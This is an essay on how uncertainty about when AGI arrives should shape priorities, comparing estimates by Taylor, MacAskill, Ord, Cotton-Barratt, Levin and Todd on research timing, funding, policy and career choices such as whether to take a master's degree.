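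Humanity could still fail after that. People might settle on their values too soon, suppress important truths, or fall for ideas that corrupt their judgement. Groups with good values might also fail to strike bargains with everyone else. Both authors think an open society is more likely to reflect well, but fear that AI could spread ideas so persuasive that open debate becomes a weakness. Taylor is most worried about this if AGI arrives in 2045. She also reasons that any society that got through a sudden takeoff without a coup or a war must be unusually competent, which should raise its chances at this last stage.

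The break-even figures for choosing 2027 over 2035 come from these printed totals: 29% for Taylor (0.27 ÷ 0.21) and 54% for MacAskill (0.068 ÷ 0.044).

Taylor's total for 2045 contains an arithmetic error. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. According to the note, someone would need to reduce the risk by 93% more in 2045 than in 2035 to do the same good, but the corrected figure is about 75%. MacAskill's factors for 2045 come to 0.042 instead of 0.043, which raises his figure from 58% to 62%. The corrections don't change the ranking, with 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 last, but they show that Taylor and MacAskill agree more closely about 2045 than the original figures suggested.

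### How far to trust the estimate

Taylor and MacAskill put little weight on the numbers. They first expected later dates to look better because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they realised that a late arrival would favour China more than they had thought. Taylor calls several of her figures "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last factor.

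Taylor and MacAskill are least certain about the estimates that matter most to the comparison. If only the first two obstacles counted, 2035's advantage over 2027 would be about 4% on Taylor's numbers and 6% on MacAskill's. The rest of the advantage comes from their guesses about people's values and how well people will reflect on them. A reader who thinks an ordinary, decent future is nearly as good as the best one could largely ignore those guesses, and would have little reason to prefer 2035 on these grounds.

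The low value of 2045 is no more secure. The biggest reason for it in Taylor's estimate is that she puts the chance of avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining at 40%, down from 55% for 2027. If she had kept 55%, the 2045 future would have been worth 0.216, slightly more than the 2027 one. For MacAskill, the biggest reason is that fewer people with good enough values would hold power. Because their reasons differ, their agreement about 2045 is weaker support than it appears.

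One reader of the note asked why anyone should expect the United States to lose its lead, and thought the note barely explained this major premise. Chip production is some reason to expect it, and any leader is more likely to fall behind in twenty years than in two. But an even chance by 2045 is still a guess, as is the assumption that Chinese dominance would be about as likely to lead to extreme concentration of power then as now. If China's chance of dominance stays at 10% on every date in Taylor's estimate, and the United States gains the difference, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration in 2045 rises from 75% to about 90%, and the value of that future rises to 0.19. That is still the lowest value of the three, although a weaker China would probably improve Taylor's later factors too.

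Differences in how much risk a person can remove can also matter more than differences in the value of the future. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin assumes that a given amount of work reduces risk three times as much if AI arrives before 2029 as it does if AI arrives between 2029 and 2036, and only a third as much if AI arrives after 2036. On these assumptions, work to reduce the risk of AI takeover does about twice as much good if aimed at a 2027 arrival as at a 2035 one, even after allowing for the better future if AI arrives in 2035. Work aimed at 2045 does about a fifth as much good as work aimed at 2035. Levin warns that his multipliers may be "totally wrong", since he crudely adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). But he would have to have overstated the advantage of 2027 over 2035 by a factor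 of about two for work aimed at 2035 to do as much good.

### Which date each kind of work should aim at

Leaving aside how likely each date is, Taylor and MacAskill think experienced people who work directly on takeover risk should plan for AGI arriving nearer 2027, funders of that work for nearer 2035, and people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover for around 2045.

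The advice to direct workers depends on whether they can reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario, which is plausible for someone already well placed. When Taylor and MacAskill wrote, that scenario was almost two years away. By November 2026 little more than a year remained, so fewer people could finish anything useful in time.

Before 2027, a shortage of people to hire would limit what funders could do with their money. By 2035, they might be able to pay for AI systems to do the work instead. Once an AI could do a job, a funder could pay for as many equally skilled copies as she could afford. This would work only if AI were good enough to do safety research but still weak enough for people to control, and stayed that way for some time. If takeoff is fast in 2035, funders may have as little time to use their money as they would in 2027. AI companies would also want the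 computing power for their own research, and might outbid the funders.

The recommendation for trajectory work is the shakiest. Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether such work could improve the future more if AGI arrives in 2045 or in 2035, so they rely on the higher chance of avoiding takeover if it arrives in 2045. That can't make much difference unless takeover is a serious danger with a 2035 arrival. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% for 2035 and 90% for 2045, trajectory work becomes only one-eighth more valuable with the later arrival.

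A loss of influence could easily cancel that gain. On MacAskill's figures, the United States has an 80% chance of beating China to AGI if it arrives in 2035, but only a 50% chance if it arrives in 2045. If a project would help only in an American-led future, its value before counting the size of the improvement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in 2035 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in 2045. The project would have to improve the future by 42% more in 2045 to do as much good. Another ten years of research might make that possible, but Taylor and MacAskill don't estimate how likely that is.

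Someone who thinks takeover is very likely if AGI arrives in 2035 has a stronger case for aiming their work at a 2045 arrival. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 40% in 2035 and 80% in 2045, the same project would be worth 25% more in 2045, even after accounting for the loss of American influence.

Some work becomes more useful as China becomes more likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill's example is building up AI safety research in China, which would take a long time. MacAskill estimates that the chance of China getting to AGI first rises from 5% in 2027 to 20% in 2035 and 50% in 2045.

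## What can be postponed, and what is lost if the early date passes

Many preparations for a late arrival of AGI can wait, but building up AI safety research in China would take so long that it has to start soon to be ready in time. If AGI is fifteen years away, a researcher can spend five years preparing for an early arrival and still have ten left for other work. She can't reverse the order, because preparations for an early arrival are of little use once the early date has passed. One reader of Delaney's essay thought this was the most relevant argument in the debate, and concluded that people should prepare for an early arrival now and for a late one afterward, if there is still time.

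Delaney's version is about *option value*, the benefit of being able to change plans. People who prepare for an early arrival have time to make a new plan if they learn that AGI is further off, but people who prepare for a late arrival have no time to do so if AGI comes early.

How much this is worth depends on what the researcher would otherwise do. Suppose she has ten working years and sees a 20% chance that AGI will arrive at the end of the first five. Five years of early-aimed work are worth 3 units if AGI arrives then, and five years of late-aimed work are worth 1 unit if it doesn't. If she plans to spend five years on each, she should start with early-aimed work. That order has an expected value of 1.4 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). The opposite order has only 0.8, because she would turn to early-aimed work just as it became useless.

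But she could also spend all ten years on late-aimed work, which would be worth 1.6 (0.8 × 2). If she postpones that work, she loses five years of it. Postponing is better only if late-aimed work in the first five years would be worth less than three quarters as much as the same work in the next five. That may well be true, because in the later years she will know more about what AGI will look like.

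People can also keep postponing the slow work forever. Suppose the chance of AGI within five years is 20% now and, if AGI hasn't arrived, still 20% in 2031 and in 2036. Someone who always does the urgent work first will never get to the slow work. There is a 51% chance that fifteen years will pass without AGI, and she will have done nothing in that time that helps with a late arrival. She could avoid this by setting a date in advance for switching to slow work, and a field could avoid it by always keeping some of its people on slow work.

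In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. This is a sensible test for a government or a whole field, but it is too strict for one person's project. Such a project can be worth doing even if an early AGI would make it fail, as long as other people are preparing for that case.

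### Work that takes many years in sequence

Some work aimed at a late AGI arrival has to start now because its steps must be done in order. Ord's Forethought essay gives two examples from his own experience. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field he called AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and it took 17 years to reach about 10,000 members.

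A new field that needs ten years to mature would be ready in 2036 if its founders started in 2026. That is two years before Ord's median date for transformative AI. If they first spent five years preparing for an early arrival, the field would not be ready until 2041, three years after that date. Extra money in the 2030s might not help much, because people have to join before they can recruit others and train before they can teach. Delaney suggests that some international agreements may also need many steps taken one after another.

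A project aimed at a late AGI arrival can wait only as long as it could still finish in time. A study of how a particular company's models behave might take a year whenever it starts, so it could be postponed. Postponing a movement or a treaty on the same reasoning would be a mistake.

### Ord's account of when labour is worth most

Ord had already tried to sort out which work should come first. In July 2014 Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.)

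Ord's main reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a danger is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and the best ways to reduce it. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might then learn that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

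He gave several reasons to start other kinds of work early. *Course setting* means checking whether a person or movement is heading in the wrong direction, and is best done early because a correction does more good the sooner it comes. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as education, political influence, or changes that make an organisation less likely to collapse. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Money and influence also suffer less from nearsightedness, because people can redirect them once they know what the problem is.

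Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. That return depends on the movement having many years to grow. If the labour grows by 20% a year, one hour becomes about 95 after 25 years, but only about 9 after 12 years and 2.5 after 5. Ord also expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people most likely to join, and warned that growing too fast might change its values or make it collapse.

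His last reason to start early is *serial depth*, the need to finish one stage before beginning the next, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain of this factor. The business examples he knew took a couple of years at most, and starting research early raises the risk of working on the wrong problem. His doubts apply more to research, where a large team can try many ideas at once, than to movements, which his example suggests can take decades.

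Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or give a movement a focus.

That decade ended in 2024. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The thresholds differ, but the expected date has hardly moved, while the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. On his 2014 schedule, direct research should be taking a growing share of effort by now, even if one still expects AGI to arrive late.

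### What uncertainty about the date adds

A year after Ord's essay, Cotton-Barratt considered what changes if nobody knows when the risk will arrive. Ord's advice to build first and do research later works well if AGI is 25 years away, but leaves little finished research if it comes in ten. An early arrival is also the more neglected case, and Cotton-Barratt added that unforeseen events might ruin long preparations before they became useful.

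He took this as a reason to do more direct research right away. The kind of research might also differ. People preparing for an early arrival could assume that AI will take a particular form and try to solve the problem for that form, while people with decades to spare could look for a more general solution.

His two models, which gave opposite answers when he put his colleagues' guesses into them, also bear on which work can wait. Both assume logarithmic returns, so an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to one divided by the total. In the first model, where work done today doesn't affect how much others do later,

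*value of a unit of work = p × n / r*

where *p* is the chance of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant present work will turn out to be, and *r* is all the work that people will do on it before they need a solution. In the second model, work attracts more work, so a 1% boost to the total lasts, and the value becomes

*value of a unit of work = p / h*

where *h* is the work done up to now. The arrival date drops out, because on a logarithmic scale a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is small or huge.

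Whether late-aimed work can be postponed depends on the model. In the first model, a unit of work done in 2036 adds as much to *r* as a unit done in 2026 and will probably be more relevant, so someone working out the details of a safety method for 2045 can wait and may benefit from doing so. In the second model, if *h* grows by 20% a year, it will be 2.5 times as large in five years, and a unit added then will do only 40% as much good as a unit added now. Someone recruiting researchers for 2045 would therefore lose more than half the value by waiting five years.

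Cotton-Barratt similarly thought that work aimed at a late arrival was mainly useful for attracting attention and further work, and that the people doing it should design it with that in mind. In an appendix, he also accounted for people being more uncertain about the difficulty of some problems than others. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and another's only three, an extra unit of work on the second would be worth twice as much. He left this out of the main model because the ratio is unlikely to be large.

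### How much early-aimed work carries over

If work is aimed at one arrival date and AGI arrives at another, *transfer* is the share of the work's value that remains. A fairly small amount of transfer can reverse the choice between aiming work at an early date and aiming it at a late one.

Suppose again that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and that useful work does three times as much good if it does. Early-aimed work is worth 3 units if AGI comes early, and late-aimed work is worth 1 unit if it comes late. If late-aimed work keeps a tenth of its usefulness in an early arrival, it is worth 0.3 units there, and its expected value is 0.86 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3). Early-aimed work has an expected value of 0.60 (0.2 × 3) if it is useless in a late arrival. If it keeps half its usefulness there, its expected value rises to 1.0 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5), and it is the better choice. The two are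 equal when early-aimed work keeps about a third of its usefulness.

The table shows how transfer changes both the expected value of early-aimed work and the credence above which it beats late-aimed work.

| Share of early-aimed work's usefulness that survives a late arrival | Expected value at a 20% credence | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 27% |
| A quarter | 0.80 | 22% |
| Half | 1.00 | 16% |
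| Three quarters | 1.20 | 8% |

Raising transfer from zero to three quarters cuts the required credence by more than two thirds. Most disagreements about forecasts would have a smaller effect, yet people spend far more time on them.

Greenblatt claims that work aimed at an early AGI carries over better to a late one than the reverse, but he gives no figures. He says such work would generally do little harm if AGI came late, though the people doing it should still think about its downsides in that case.

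His claim is believable for work such as protecting AI companies against theft or finding ways to test models for dangerous behaviour, but much less so for work that depends on who is in charge today. Ord says that anyone who takes a late arrival seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world.

Early-aimed work can also stay useful in a late arrival but add little, because someone else might have done it in the meantime. A test that a researcher invents in 2026 may still work in 2040, but if somebody else would have invented it by 2032, she has only given it to the field six years sooner. This is less likely to be true of late-aimed work that helps in an early arrival, because other people would have had little time to do the same thing. Greenblatt may therefore be right that early-aimed work stays useful more often and still overestimate how much it adds.

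### Handing unfinished research to AI

Research planned for a late AGI arrival would be more useful in an early one if AI could finish it. The essay *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues this about research that would take people decades. Once AI systems can do alignment research, their users will have to tell them what to work on. Even a research agenda that is far from complete would give users something to hand over, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. The argument applies mainly to theoretical subjects such as agent foundations, which studies how goal-directed systems reason. Work on monitoring current models may have practical uses soon anyway.

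This deserves to be taken more seriously now than when the essay appeared in 2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes leading models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and reports that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But a proof is easier to hand over to an AI than a research agenda, because mathematicians agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis says and what would count as proving it, while much of the remaining work in agent foundations is to find the right question.

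One reader of the essay objected that AI researchers will pursue an agenda only if someone assigns them to it, so a line of research that company leaders don't respect may make no progress. Another replied that companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, so outsiders could run the research themselves. But companies may keep their strongest models private, and outsiders may not be able to afford enough computing power. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day at work, which few independent researchers could afford.

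Trust is a harder problem, because people who don't yet know how to align AI can't be sure that the AI doing the alignment research is trying to help. One reader therefore thought it most valuable to prepare a way of checking whether an approach works. Another guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. This reader also worried that a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas, and suspected theorists of looking for reasons to carry on as before.

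The argument can matter a good deal even if only part of it is right. In the transfer example, suppose AI could help late-aimed work keep a third of its usefulness after an early arrival, rather than a tenth. Late-aimed work would then have an expected value of 1.0, the same as early-aimed work that keeps half its usefulness. Researchers who are counting on this help from AI should probably write down their questions and ways to check the answers before working out the details. One reader also suggested leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy.

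Some research can't be rushed in this way. Another reader gave the example of ageing, where much of the work is measuring very slow changes in the body. AI could analyse the measurements quickly, but someone must first spend years collecting them.

### Lost credibility and the reception of *AI 2027*

People who prepare for an early arrival that doesn't happen lose the other work they could have done. They may also damage their chances of helping with a late arrival, most obviously because the public stops believing them. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work aimed at an early arrival grew too large and seemed to convey confidence that AI was coming soon, it might "look silly" when the date passed and make it harder to get attention for a later arrival.

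Cotton-Barratt also saw why even people who had given sensible probabilities would look wrong. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, people usually look back with a better understanding and conclude that it was never going to. Someone who gives an early arrival a 20% chance should therefore expect to look wrong four times out of five. He thought the fear of looking wrong probably put too many people off work aimed at an early arrival.

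*AI 2027* is the obvious case because so many people heard of it. According to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. Its opening did little to prevent people from taking it as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it their "best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy. They added a clarifying note only in November 2025, seven months after publication.

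When the group's December 2025 model gave later dates, newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said such reports contained substantial errors. Several newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

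The revision produced these headlines before 2027 had begun, so the reaction to an uneventful 2027 might be much worse. Ord expects some people to dismiss the forecasters, or the wider group that warns about AI, when the year comes. But there is little sign that the forecasters lost their audience because of the revision. In July 2026 they gave Axios the first look at their next proposal, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, and most Americans polled in September said that AI might threaten human survival. However, press coverage and polls are only a rough guide to whether officials trust a group.

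The original date may not pass uneventfully anyway, and it is too early to say whether *AI 2027* will be remembered as a false alarm. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that the speedup from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, which released richer data, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

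Forecasting that AGI is far away carries the same kind of risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated progress. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, as what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Officials who relied on the slower forecasts would also have had reason to feel misled.

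Forecasters can limit the damage by always giving a range of dates instead of a single date. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. A member of the *AI 2027* team accepted that the team should have made its uncertainty clearer at the start or set the story in a later year, and said they hoped to set future scenarios further out. Publishing the grades and announcing revisions in both directions, as AI Futures Project did again in April 2026, should also help, at least with people who read more than the headlines.

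None of this would help much if the warnings led governments or companies to slow AI down. AGI would then arrive later than forecast, and the forecasters would look wrong. The November forecasts are conditional on there being no substantial slowdown, but people may forget that. Forecasters who ask for a slowdown should therefore say beforehand what they expect to see if they get one.

### Exhaustion and personal sacrifices

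People who work as though AGI were two years away may wear themselves out. Someone who works 25% longer hours for two years gains half a year of work. If she then has to stop for a year to recover, and AGI comes late, she has lost twice as much as she gained. The extra hours might still have been worth it if AGI had arrived within the two years, so the case for them depends on how likely an early arrival is and how badly the hours affect her.

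The evidence for this harm is anecdotal. After METR's report in November, Kokotajlo described himself as "scared, sad, and angry", and others working on AI risk made similar statements. Some people have saved less money or put off having children because of short timelines. Saving less for a few years is a modest sacrifice for someone who takes a 20% chance of upheaval seriously. Putting off children may be easy to reverse at 25, but it becomes harder to reverse with age and may be impossible by 40.

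Ord compares preparing for AGI to a race that might be either a sprint or a marathon. Most people should probably choose a pace they could keep up for a decade, and reserve exceptional effort for a few months when it would clearly make a difference. They can also limit themselves to sacrifices they could undo, such as delaying a house purchase rather than draining their savings.

### Compromises with those now in power

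If AGI is about to arrive, today's company leaders and officials will make the important decisions, and it may seem worth making large compromises to influence them. As Ord warned, those compromises may achieve nothing if AGI comes late. By 2035 a financial crash might have destroyed the leading AI companies, and there will have been two more presidential elections.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how such pressures arise. Mother Jones reports that METR can investigate companies only with their permission, and that Anthropic plans to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Needing that permission gives METR an obvious reason to avoid offending the companies. During the study, Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's authors, who declined it. METR acknowledged in May that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that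 METR softened its findings, and it published the conflicts itself.

METR takes no money from AI laboratories, and its rules now require an employee in the same position to withdraw from the project. Other groups could copy both policies. Laws that gave auditors a right to inspect AI companies would do more, because auditors could then publish unwelcome findings without losing access. Individuals have fewer protections, but before taking a job they can decide what would make them resign, and tell someone else what they decided.

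### Policies for the wrong decade

A policy designed for an early arrival can do harm if AGI comes late. Ord's example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If AGI arrives soon, they keep scarce computing power from a rival when it matters most. If AGI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, with a strong incentive to do so, and might have moved ahead. Ord says White House officials considered this while drafting the controls but were focused on shorter timelines.

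In terms of the earlier example, such a policy has negative transfer. For someone who thinks an early arrival has a 20% chance, a policy that would do 3 units of good in that case is worth adopting only if it would do less than 0.75 units of harm in a late arrival (0.2 × 3 = 0.8 × 0.75). At a 40% chance, the limit rises to 2 units of harm.

It is uncertain whether the chip controls will fail this test. Ord says only that they "may well have backfired" by 2035. China might have built a chip industry anyway, in which case the only count against the controls is that they sped it up. The controls may also have left China with fewer chips than it wanted for several years, which would have some value even if AGI came in the early 2030s.

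Governments can write an expiry or review date into this kind of policy, so that officials have to reconsider the original forecast. This works best when the harm builds up slowly and stops when the policy does. It works less well for export controls, because China would keep its new factories and engineers after the United States lifted the restrictions. Before adopting a measure that would be hard to undo, officials should work out what its effects would be if AGI arrived in 2035 or 2040, even if they expect AGI much sooner.

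## Choosing between starting work now and training first

Someone who wants to work on AI risk can often take a junior job straight away or spend a few years training for a better one. Training delays their useful work but lets them do more later, so it is most worthwhile if AGI comes late.

The wait can be long. Suppose training takes *t* years and raises a person's yearly impact by a fraction *b* from then on. She does more good than if she had started work at once only if her useful career, counting the training, lasts longer than

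*t × (1 + b) / b*

years. Two years of training for a 40% gain take seven years to pay off. If the gain is 100%, they take four.

### Levin's master's degree

In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin imagines a student deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. That advantage lasts until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV matters more. Otherwise her impact is the same every year.

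If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options are equally good. Starting now gives her seven years of work. Getting the degree first leaves her five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, which also comes to seven. When Levin spreads the arrival over a range of dates, the degree is slightly better.

Levin then argues that she should instead consider when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which fall both before and after the technical milestones. Some come shortly before or after the first AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives that, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve civilisation. His weights come from a conversation with Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The decisions therefore come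 noticeably later than the dates Greenblatt forecasts for AI capabilities.

If the student studied first, she would miss the decisions made before 2029, a loss of 0.15. She would then be 40% more effective for the decisions made from 2029 to 2036, a gain of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. Decisions after 2036 don't affect the comparison, because by then the degree makes no difference. Studying first is therefore the better choice, with a total of 0.63 against 0.60 for starting work now.

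Finally, Levin weights each period by his leverage multipliers and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The degree is now clearly the worse choice. The student would give up 44% of the total to be 40% more effective during the next 43%, which gains her the equivalent of only 17%.

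The multipliers are rough, and Levin thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. But starting work now is better than the degree whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, since 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18. Levin's figure of 3 could be more than double the true value and the student should still start work. Even if the degree went on helping her after 2036, the threshold would rise only to about 1.6.

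The result is more sensitive to two of the other inputs. If the decisions before 2029 make up 18% of the total instead of 15%, and the later shares shrink in proportion, starting work now comes out ahead even without a multiplier. Greenblatt's weights predate METR's November report, so anyone who moved their forecasts earlier after that report has probably passed that point. The other input is experience. A student who starts work in 2027 will be better at her job by 2029, so the 40% has to be the degree's advantage over two years of practice. If it is only an advantage over a complete beginner, and two years in the job would make her just 7% more effective, starting work now again comes out ahead without a multiplier.

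A third assumption favours starting work. In Levin's calculation, work affects only the decisions made while the student is doing it, but a junior policy officer's research may take two years to influence anything. She would then affect decisions from 2029 if she started work now, and from 2031 if she took the degree first. Neither plan would affect decisions before 2029, so the threefold multiplier would no longer affect the comparison. If the decisions of 2029–2032 are spread evenly, the two plans are almost equal, at 0.45 without the degree and 0.455 with it. Levin's conclusion is therefore most convincing for people whose work takes effect within months.

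### Working first and studying later

The student could also work in 2027 and 2028, then take the degree in 2029 and 2030 if it still looks worthwhile. Levin doesn't calculate this option. The table compares the plans using his figures, and again spreads the decisions of 2029–2032 evenly across those years. It leaves out decisions after 2036, which are worth the same under every plan.

| Plan | Value without leverage multipliers | Value with a multiplier of 3 before 2029 |
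|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Degree in 2027–2028, then work | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Work, then degree in 2029–2030 | 0.605 | 0.905 |

Postponing the degree has a large benefit if the multiplier is right and only a small downside if it is wrong. By 2029 the student will know whether AGI has arrived, which jobs people in the field value, and whether she likes the work. The plan depends on her being able to get a place later and still being willing to live like a student. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and says he probably won't go back.

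He doesn't claim that nobody should take a master's, and he points out that it is a fairly flexible investment. If AGI doesn't come before 2029, a graduate can use what she learned in many different jobs.

Doctorates are harder to fit into this calculation. They take longer, but a doctoral student in a relevant subject spends much of the time doing research, so she doesn't lose five full years of work. If Levin's student could do 60% of her usual work while studying, she would break even despite his threefold multiplier (0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18). Some research careers also require a doctorate. Someone who wants one of those would have to choose a different career to start work now, and her decision may depend far more on which career suits her than on when AGI comes.

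### Ord's book

In his Forethought essay, Ord describes facing a similar choice about whether to write another book. He allows five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it published, and give people a year or more to absorb it. He reached the opposite conclusion because a one in five chance of being too late still leaves 80% of the book's value.

When Toby Ord started *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he wasn't sure he should write it, because AGI might be too close. There turned out to be time, and he often meets people working on the biggest risks who say the book inspired them to do that work. Its success shows how valuable a slow project can be, but it doesn't prove that the decision was right, since he could have had the same odds and been unlucky.

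The 80% accounts only for the chance of being late. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than lateness. Let *R* be how many times as much good the slow project would do as the best quick one if AGI were far away. Let *q* be the chance that AGI comes too soon for it, and *L* the extra value of quick work because few people are doing it yet. The slow project is better when

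*R × (1 − q) > L*

With a 20% chance of being too late and no difference in neglectedness, the slow project needs to be only 1.25 times as good as the quick one. If *L* is 3, it needs to be 3.75 times as good. If *L* is 3 and the chance of being too late is 50%, it needs to be six times as good.

Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. He thinks so because the best option is often several times better than the second best, though he has no data on this. The guess implies quite a large discount for slow projects. If lateness were the only problem, a five-year project would lose only to a quick project that was already at least 80% as good. For half of all slow projects to lose, either close rivals must be very common or neglectedness must matter a lot.

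Ord made the point more strongly in July 2026. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the published summary of his interview with Wiblin, a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could arrive first. That loss is easily outweighed if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

Ord and Levin reach different answers partly because they use different forecasts. Greenblatt, whom Levin largely follows, sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within about the time Ord needs for a book. Under Levin's adjusted weights, a book begun in January 2027 would keep 38% of its value instead of 80%.

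The size of the payoff matters more. Even at 38%, a book is worth writing if it would do more than 2.6 times as much good as the quick alternative. Levin's degree offers only 1.4 times as much each year, so a fairly small discount makes it the worse choice. If the degree were instead the only way into a job where the student would have ten times the impact, she would gain nine times as much by studying as she lost, using Levin's multipliers (9 × 0.45 against 0.45). Both men could accept both calculations and still disagree about how often slow projects offer a payoff that large.

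People should be careful about assuming that their own project will have a large payoff. Ord had better grounds for expecting one than a first-time author would, because he had already written an influential book. An estimate of the payoff should also average over all possible outcomes, including the quite likely one in which hardly anyone reads the book.

### Why people with the same forecast should choose differently

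People who agree about when AGI will arrive may differ greatly in what they could do about it. In a May 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows, perhaps in 2028–2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

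A student who has just started college could do little in the first scenario, because AGI might arrive before they graduate. Todd estimates that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential position in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore thinks younger people should usually prepare for AGI to arrive somewhat later than in the first scenario, even though it might arrive before they are ready. People who are already established have less to gain from waiting and can concentrate on preparing for an early arrival.

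Levin's multipliers fall ninefold from the first period to the last, so a tenfold rise in ability over that time would more than make up for the drop. But Todd compares a new graduate with an official who succeeded, and most people who enter government never become very influential. If one in ten did, and the other nine stayed as effective as they were at the start, the average gain would be 1.9-fold. That would not make up even for the threefold drop after 2028. A student therefore has a much better case for waiting if she has strong evidence that she would rise quickly.

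Todd says the best year to aim for is where a person's rising ability crosses AI's falling leverage. More exactly, it is the year when her ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than the leverage falls. Someone whose ability grows by 30% a year gains by aiming a year later as long as leverage falls by less than 23% a year. For an established official who improves by 5% a year, leverage has to fall by less than 5%. These two people could rightly aim for dates ten years apart even with the same forecast.

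Whether someone can get a job now can matter as much as seniority. Levin's example assumes that the student can start a policy job in January 2027. If she would need a year to find one, the degree would take away only half as much working time. With his threefold multiplier, the loss is then 0.225 against a gain of 0.18. The degree is still the worse choice, but a slightly better course or a longer job search would change that. Someone with an offer from a safety team at a leading AI company has a much stronger reason to start now, because the offer may be gone in two years and the team's work could take effect quickly.

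The choice also depends on personal fit. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* estimates that people can probably achieve at least ten times more in a path that suits them well. If that is roughly right, choosing a suitable job matters more than Levin's threefold multiplier. The guide says it is probably better to excel at something for two years than to be mediocre at directly relevant work for four, because excelling opens up better opportunities.

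It is hard for people to judge in advance whether a job will suit them. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who most wanted to remain a philosopher. She moved into evidence-based policy, then AI ethics, and eventually led the AI policy team at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Todd says she now finds the subject very interesting. Someone may learn more about whether a job suits them by trying it for a few months than by thinking further about AGI timelines.

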